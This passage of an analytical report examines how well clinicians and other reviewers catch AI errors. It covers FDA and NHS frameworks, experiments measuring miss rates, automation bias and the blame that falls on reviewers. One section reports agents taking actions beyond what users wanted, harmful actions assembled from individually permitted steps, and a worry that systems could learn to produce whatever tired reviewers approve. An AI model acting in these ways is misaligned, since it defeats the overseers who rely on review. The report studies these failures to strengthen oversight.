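- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

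The FDA reads the third criterion as covering options for the professional to consider, not a specific instruction. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends just that option, as long as it meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A tool that recommends a single dose of a blood thinner might qualify on similar grounds, provided the decision could wait.

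For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining to clinicians in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical validation. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and flagging any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This is good advice for safety cases too. If a dosing tool flagged missing kidney results, the clinician would have a much better chance of spotting an overdose that would otherwise look normal.

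Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA considers software that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours to be a device, whereas comparable software with a longer horizon can avoid enforcement. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are also devices. At the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours necessarily fails, and that use in acute care does not by itself determine whether software fails.

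Before 2026, the FDA considered urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that moving urgency to the fourth criterion changed little in practice and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. A software developer could borrow the chemical engineers' approach and measure how long clinicians take to check the basis for a recommendation.

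The FDA justifies its position partly by citing automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. It considers the bias worse in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to weigh other information. That seems right, but clinicians with plenty of time can also over-rely on software. The FDA considers the level of automation as well as urgency, but neither indicates how carefully clinicians will read the software's advice a year later.

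The legal test concerns what the software is intended to enable, not how clinicians actually perform. The guidance says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion. When someone at the town hall asked what kind of testing would demonstrate adequate independent review, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations, though it might ask for information in doubtful cases. The official also said that software built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

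There is a reasonable case for this exclusion, because clinicians have long used textbooks, guidelines and dose tables without the FDA testing whether they read them critically, and regulating every reminder for a blood test would be a poor use of the agency's time. But a hospital can't treat the exclusion as evidence that its clinicians will catch a tool's errors. If the dosing tool falls outside device regulation because clinicians can check it, the FDA will not have reviewed whether they catch its errors, so the hospital has more reason to measure that itself.

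### Testing the clinician and the device together

For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA proposed more detailed advice in January 2025. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime, and has separate appendices on validating performance and evaluating usability. It continues earlier work that includes the guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices that the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. One principle is that developers should focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" instead of the model alone.

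The draft doesn't appear to be final yet. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the centre plans to issue a final version. An FDA agenda puts it on the B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources permit. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that AI guidance was also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In any case, FDA guidance generally consists of recommendations that manufacturers don't have to follow.

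The established way to test a clinician and an AI together, at least in medical imaging, is a reader study. Researchers assemble cases in which they know the right answer, usually from biopsies, follow-up or a panel of experts. In a common design, several clinicians each read every case twice, once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they are unlikely to remember the case. Some start with the AI and others without it, which stops practice from favouring either condition. In a quicker variant, each clinician gives an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. This design suits a product that clinicians will use in that order, but it can't show what happens when they see the AI's output first.

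A reader study usually reports whether clinicians do better with the AI on average. A safety case that credits the clinician with catching the AI's errors needs a different result, which is how clinicians do on the cases that the AI got wrong. The two can point in opposite directions, as these invented figures show:

| Cases | Number | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
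| AI correct | 180 | 85.6% | 95% |
| AI wrong | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| All cases | 200 | 85% | 90.5% |

The AI raises overall accuracy from 85% to 90.5%, so the device is probably worth having. But clinicians accept half of the wrong answers it shows them, so their miss rate is 0.5 and their risk reduction factor is only 2. Without the AI, they would have got 20% of those cases wrong. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the improvement in the last row, but a hospital that used the same study to justify a miss rate of 0.1 would understate it by a factor of five.

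An accurate AI also leaves few errors to study. With ten clinicians, the invented study has 200 readings of wrong AI answers, but only 20 distinct wrong answers, and all ten clinicians may struggle with the same ones. To fix this, the researchers would need more cases in which the AI is wrong, rather than more clinicians. They could collect cases over a longer period or plant false outputs.

Reader studies also tend to include a much higher share of diseased patients than clinics see, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. As in a test with too many seeded errors, clinicians may be more alert than usual. Since every clinician opens every case, the study can measure detection but provides little evidence about coverage or whether anyone acts in time. A manufacturer could use such a study to support a claim about what clinicians can do with the device, but the hospital would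 still have to find out how they use it on a busy ward.

### Clinical safety cases in the NHS

England's National Health Service has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each also keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report, which uses the log and other evidence to argue that the software is safe enough to use.

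A hazard log records each hazard, its possible causes and effects, its controls, and a rating of the risk before and after those controls. Logs commonly group the controls under headings such as design, testing, training and business process. A clinician's review of doses would come under business process and a course on the tool's known weaknesses under training, and both can lower the recorded risk.

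The log makes the reliance on people easy to see, but not how much they are assumed to reduce the risk. A safety officer who lowers the risk rating of an overdose from "medium" to "low" because clinicians check every dose might be assuming that the checks cut the risk by a factor of two or by a factor of 50, and nobody could tell which from the log. The officer could make the claim testable by adding the miss rate that the new rating assumes.

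Splitting the standards makes sense because a manufacturer can't train a hospital's staff or decide how many patients each clinician sees. But a control can get lost in the handover between the two. The manufacturer may lower its own rating on the assumption that every hospital will train its clinicians to check kidney results. If the hospital copies that lower rating into its own log without arranging the training, both logs will look complete even though the control isn't in place.

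The safety case can also conflict with the manufacturer's other documents. *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, by the British consultancy Hardian Health, describes companies that develop a DCB0129 safety case in parallel with their ISO 14971 analysis and add a section on the EU AI Act later. The documents may each be defensible but incoherent together. Hardian Health lists the relation between human oversight and automation bias among the areas where risks can be missed between documents. For example, one file might credit clinicians with catching most errors while another lists over-reliance as a likely hazard. Comparing the two would be an easy way to find a defeater.

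### The incentive to keep a clinician in the loop

Regulators sort devices into risk classes, and a higher class generally brings more outside scrutiny. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a framework in 2014, to which the FDA still refers developers, in which the clinician's role can affect the risk category of software. It has four categories, with IV the highest. For a patient in a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in category IV, while software that only informs a clinician's decision is in category II. The categories reflect a common way of thinking about risk, but they aren't legal classes.

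A device's classification depends on its intended use, which the manufacturer writes. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the consultant Ankeet Tanna argues that manufacturers have come to use the clinician as a "crutch" to move risk from their products to users, partly to keep a low classification. Tanna adds that manufacturers are often vague about the clinician's role. They may not say whether clinicians should rely on the AI's output or form their own view first. Clinicians who see the output first are more likely to repeat its errors, so two hospitals could follow the same vague instructions and have very different miss rates.

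Clinicians may also have to supervise several AI tools at once, each with its own weaknesses. Each manufacturer can describe reviewing its own product as a small task, even when the combined work is more than anyone has time for. Tanna also worries that clinicians who rely on AI will eventually lose the skills they need to check it. Hardian Health has a commercial interest in this criticism because it advises companies that want to make bolder claims for their products. Still, a miss rate could plausibly rise in these ways after a device reaches the market.

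In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and fellow clinicians argue in *The BMJ* that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. Their example is a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's answer may lead to an unnecessary procedure, but rejecting it means writing a justification and facing liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a health forum's summary of a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, reports their similar conclusion that oversight often becomes cursory approval under time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

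Clinicians can still be useful reviewers. Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends and indemnifies doctors and dentists, says the reason for human oversight is that people bring professional judgement and knowledge of context. That knowledge can be valuable to a safety case because it may be independent of the software. If a patient mentions starting a herbal remedy that isn't in the record, the clinician can spot a dangerous interaction that the tool could not detect.

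Both doctors and patients want clinicians to keep this role. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine decisions without a physician's oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites another survey, in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the specialist performing an endoscopy necessary. These figures are good evidence of what people will accept, but they don't measure how many errors clinicians catch, and doctors have an obvious stake in keeping final authority. EMARKETER also describes the opposing view of the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel that AI alone could come to outperform doctors who use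 it.

Many defenders of clinical judgement accept that a clinician's presence isn't enough. In a commentary presented in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set conditions much like those of Kasneci and Kasneci: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time, the authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. This matters because a clinician who can't manage without the tool is in a poor position to reject its advice.

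Critics and defenders could therefore agree that a manufacturer that wants a lower risk class because a clinician reviews the output should have to show that the review works. The FDA could consider a similar requirement, since in August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, which represents manufacturers among others, supports that approach. But if a device scores lower for independence only because its label requires a clinician's approval, manufacturers will have the same incentive as before.

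### Devices without routine review

Regulation doesn't always require a clinician to check each output. Oxipit, a client of Hardian Health, developed software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists. Hardian Health says the product is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four main EU classes, and that a person regularly audits a sample of its reports. It cites Skin Analytics as another company that has shown that clinicians can rely directly on an AI's output, but concedes that such claims need more evidence.

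In some devices, human control could itself be a hazard. RAPS's textbook chapter gives the example of a machine learning robot for eye surgery, which may have to act too quickly and precisely for a surgeon to supervise each movement. A surgeon who intervened might know too little about the robot's state and make things worse. The chapter suggests that continuous oversight and periodic review of past results would be more effective. This is a textbook argument, not a regulatory requirement, but it follows the logic of ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to consider the risks that their controls introduce.

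Without routine review, the safety case can't rely on the clinician to catch the software's errors, so the software has to meet the safety target without that help. An audit adds only limited protection. Suppose a system clears 10,000 chest X-rays a month as normal and ten of them show disease. If a radiologist audits a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that the audit will miss all ten. The audit would be more likely to reveal a sharp rise in errors, and the hospital could then suspend the system, but the sample would not include most of the patients whose disease had already been missed.

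## How often reviewers catch AI errors

The hospital in the dosing example needs clinicians who miss at most one harmful recommendation in ten. Few experiments have found people doing that well. In the experiments that come closest to measuring a miss rate, reviewers missed between a quarter and nearly nine in ten of the AI's errors. The results vary so much partly because the experiments differ in who the reviewers were, how obvious the errors were and how often they occurred.

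### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Much of the discussion goes back to a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

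| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column implies miss rates from about 55% for the most experienced group to 80% for the least. A safety case shouldn't copy these numbers, because a wrong BI-RADS rating isn't always a missed cancer, and a product that got 30% of its ratings wrong would be unusually bad. The experiment also didn't test reviewers without AI suggestions, only with right or wrong ones, so some of those 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to rate. Still, the experiment refutes the idea that a specialist who looks at the same image as the AI will normally notice when the AI is wrong.

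A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers each read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This result is encouraging, but 30 readings are too few to conclude that AI errors don't sway experts, and they clearly did sway experts in the mammography experiment.

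### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received recommendations without these errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

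These averages understate the effect because half the cases in the flawed group contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on error-free cases, physicians correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the flawed ones, a miss rate of nearly 40%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the miss rate among those who did may have been even higher.

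*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The study gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered first, then saw the answer, with citations, from a model with access to medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician got worse.

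The paper's counts also allow a miss rate to be worked out, and it is much less flattering. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. In the other 44 they had started with a wrong answer, and none of them ended with the right one. So they finished with a wrong answer in 61 of 92 cases, or 66%. On their own they would have got 48% of the same questions wrong. In terms of the dependence formulas from nuclear engineering, that is

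$$a = \frac{0.66 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.35$$

which lies between THERP's moderate and high levels.

The physicians' mistakes also tended to coincide with the model's. Unaided, they answered 73% of questions correctly where the model was right, but only 52% where it was wrong. A hospital that judged its clinicians by their accuracy on ordinary cases would therefore overestimate their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. The study used exam-style questions and a fairly weak model, so the exact figures won't hold in a hospital. The correlation probably will, to some extent, because rare diseases and ambiguous descriptions are hard for both physicians and models.

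### When people and AI do well together

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a warning about badly designed oversight. A pair can do worse than the AI and still do much better than the person, for example if the person scores 70% alone, the AI 90% and the pair 85%. Later trials with doctors are consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but didn't clearly do better than the AI by itself.

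Some combinations of humans and AI do succeed on the measure that matters to patients. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, AI sorted the mammograms of about 40,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. A similar number of women had the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% less reading, and 203 in the other group. This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong, and the gain could have come mostly from the sorting.

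*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to that question. It reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 of these as harm from adopting its error. That is a tenth, exactly the rate the dosing hospital needs. But the count probably leaves out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, even though those patients would also have had a wrong diagnosis, so a tenth is better treated as a lower limit on the miss rate. The AI being right about 98% of the time also contributed a lot to the trial's good overall result.

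### Approving what an agent does

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before steps such as running commands or sending files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest seeded test of these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

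Testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, which is a miss rate of 86% and a risk reduction factor of about 1.2. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its classifier. Real users may also be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. But the conditions favoured catching errors, because the commands were obviously dangerous and every tester saw one.

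The figures also show that a person may add little to an automated check. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so the testers and the classifier together would have missed 110. Multiplying their two miss rates would predict about 100. As with the dermatology questions, what the machine missed was harder for people too.

Some harmful actions look innocent when a reviewer is asked to approve them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into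 four groups and had each person decide whether to approve each of 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
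| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from arranging it well could be due to chance. Even in the best group, the risk reduction factor was only about 4, and each decision took twice as long as with the short description. The statements about consequences were always correct in this study, but in practice software would have to work out the consequences. The researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

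Outside experiments, many people stop reading permission prompts or turn them off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Careful users might approve nearly as many, so the stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Coverage in those sessions is zero.

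*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the command's effect clear. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it can't show how often review works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. An agent that treats past approvals as permission for similar actions could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave without really considering them.

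Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this should be expected, because an agent's user is trying to get a job done while also judging each step for safety, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. It is a position paper without a new experiment, but the seeded test fits its account of people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, a system could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. That is plausible, though the paper doesn't demonstrate it.

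People do no better when someone else has taken over the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which few of the 303 participants noticed the takeover.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies have long had engineers review each other's changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at one company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

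Those figures imply that each reviewer gave substantive reviews to about a tenth more pull requests than before, so they don't seem to have become lazy. There was just far more code, and the company sent much of it to automated reviewers. A safety case from 2024 that assumed 39% coverage would have been badly out of date by 2026.

Yet the share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against the view that less human review must mean more harm. Perhaps the changes that lost their human reviewer were the safe ones, or the automated reviewers caught the problems instead. In either case, the company couldn't credit its human reviewers with the result. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

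Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-generated code. But the paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change labelled as a human's or an AI's. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since judging one small labelled change is different from reviewing a whole pull request from an agent. Still, a company would be relying on weak evidence if it assumed that its engineers take extra care with AI-generated code because they say they do.

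### Why reviewers miss errors

If a hospital knows only that its clinicians miss 40% of AI errors, it can't tell what to change. One possible cause is automation bias. The inexperienced readers of brain scans are an example, because they judged many of the same scans correctly without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models worsen this bias by sounding confident, but none of the studies it identified had tested that directly.

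Someone who does check can still go wrong by seeing the AI's answer first. This is called anchoring, where the person starts from the AI's answer and looks for reasons to accept it. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people checked the work of an agent that browses the web. Those who accepted a wrong answer had often been persuaded by reading the agent's steps, and they justified the answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

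Vigilance declines with time on the task. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test looks like an example of this, though it compares different testers at different points in a session. People also overlook what they rarely see, as Swain and Guttmann noted of industrial inspectors, and this can happen even when they are rested. A clinician who has seen one bad dose in the past year has good reason to expect the next dose to be fine, even at the start of a shift. A break would restore the clinician's attention but not change that expectation.

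Time pressure can make even an alert, sceptical and competent reviewer miss errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw all the relevant facts needed 17 seconds more than those who saw a short description, or about twice as long. A reviewer with a quota may not have that extra time, let alone the half hour that a real investigation takes.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed too. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would also have become worse at noticing what the AI overlooks.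 Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they have to take over.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most natural remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model disagreed with. No comparison group saw the model's answer first, so the study can't show how much worse that would have been. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and doctors did better than with conventional resources either way. Recording a first answer also lets the hospital see how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement.

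Explanations have done little to help reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. Citations can mislead in the same way. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

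Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. Hossain and colleagues had more success showing reviewers what the agent had done and what the user had originally asked for. These facts came from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account, which may be why they helped more than explanations usually do.

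Forced pauses and questions, such as asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, are meant to make people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, but also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Users who dislike a pause will look for a way to turn it off, as many already have with permission prompts. Pauses also take up reviewers' time, so they probably suit a few dangerous actions better than every action.

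Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable seems to do little to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, cite similar findings for programmers.

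In the trial in Pakistan, physicians were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether training helped. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating staff, enforcing breaks and having experts regularly work without AI. These are sensible ideas, but they don't test whether these measures reduce the number of errors that people miss.

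### Applying the results elsewhere

None of these experiments involved a clinician approving doses of a blood thinner. Even among themselves they differ in ways that affect the result:

| Task | AI outputs that were wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a coding agent's commands | One prompt per session | 86% |
| Diagnosing lung tissue | 2.3% | Probably at least 10% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 12.5% | 66% |
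| Rating mammograms | 24% | 55% to 80% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 50% | Nearly 40%, by a rough estimate |
| Approving an agent's file and email actions | 50% | 24% to 55% |

Apart from the pathology trial, reviewers tended to miss fewer errors where errors were common. This fits the idea that people overlook rare things, but the tasks and reviewers differ too much for the table to prove it. If the pattern is real, experiments with many errors make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, set out to study this problem with mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening.

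The kind of error matters at least as much. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the obviously dangerous commands in the seeded test, but in the company's earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two tests may have used different versions of the classifier, and 52 cases is a small sample. Still, real errors often come with a partial excuse that planted ones usually lack, such as an instruction to clean something up. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the display arranged the facts around the consequence.

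People may also be more or less careful when they know they are being studied. A physician in a trial may read more closely because a researcher is scoring the answers, or less closely because no patient will get the drug. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, whereas a developer who approves the wrong command can lose a week of code. An employer could reduce this problem by planting errors in ordinary work without saying when, provided it stops the errors before they do harm.

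For some uses, there are no experimental results to apply. The ultrasound review found no experiment in which sonographers saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions while scanning a patient. A manufacturer of an AI tool for sonographers could cite the mammography results as a reason for concern, but would have no measured miss rate for its own users.

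## Reviewers who carry the blame without the control

When a reviewer misses an AI system's error and someone gets hurt, people tend to blame the reviewer, who was the last person in a position to stop it. Sometimes that is fair, but the public or a court can also blame a reviewer who had little chance of preventing the harm. A safety case that assumes a responsible reviewer is able to prevent harm will credit the reviewer with reducing a risk that hasn't changed.

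### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone is designed to absorb the force of a crash. When the system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest human, even if that person had limited control over what happened. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

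One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but although they could act, they didn't know enough to act well. Managers who had put up with weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe got much less attention.

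In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

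Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover causes a crash, the certified software hasn't malfunctioned, so only the pilot can have failed. A safety case for a dosing tool can have the same effect if it assumes that clinicians will catch overdoses. When an overdose gets through, the tool may still be within its stated error rate, while the clinician has failed to do what the safety case assumed.

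Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no radiation, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that timing mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish is also describing public perception, and a court may assign blame differently.

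### The liability sink argument

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a related argument about English law. As a heat sink takes up unwanted heat, a liability sink takes up liability for errors that it did little to cause. Lawton, who was head of clinical AI at an NHS trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among the paper's competing interests. The argument has four premises:

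1. The clinician can only accept the AI's recommendation or replace it.
2. The clinician can't see how the AI reached the recommendation.
3. The clinician must make the final decision.
4. If the patient is harmed and sues, the clinician is the easiest defendant.

Suppose a system uses a patient's electronic records to recommend that they start insulin. The clinician can also examine the patient and ask what they want, which the system can't easily take into account. But the clinician has no way to feed what they learn back into the recommendation. If they reject it, they return to ordinary practice for that patient, as if the system were switched off.

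This premise doesn't establish much by itself. A clinician who can overrule the system has full power to prevent a wrong prescription, unlike a driver whose car warns them 0.2 seconds before a collision. The more serious limitation is in the second premise, because the clinician may not know what data the developer trained the system on, or that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Seeing the recommendation may also make the clinician doubt a correct judgement. Lawton and colleagues note that deciding before looking at the AI's answer helps only when the two agree, since otherwise the clinician still has to choose without knowing why they differ.

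The third premise comes from NHS guidance in England, under which a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

The fourth depends on how patients can sue. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient has to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when the software is opaque. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. It also assesses defects at the time of supply, so later updates don't count. A negligence claim against the clinician usually needs less evidence. It also gives the patient a defendant with money, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital may pay, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault.

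The clinician can then ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act, but must show that the developer is liable too, which is the difficult task the patient avoided. The developer's contract may also exclude such claims.

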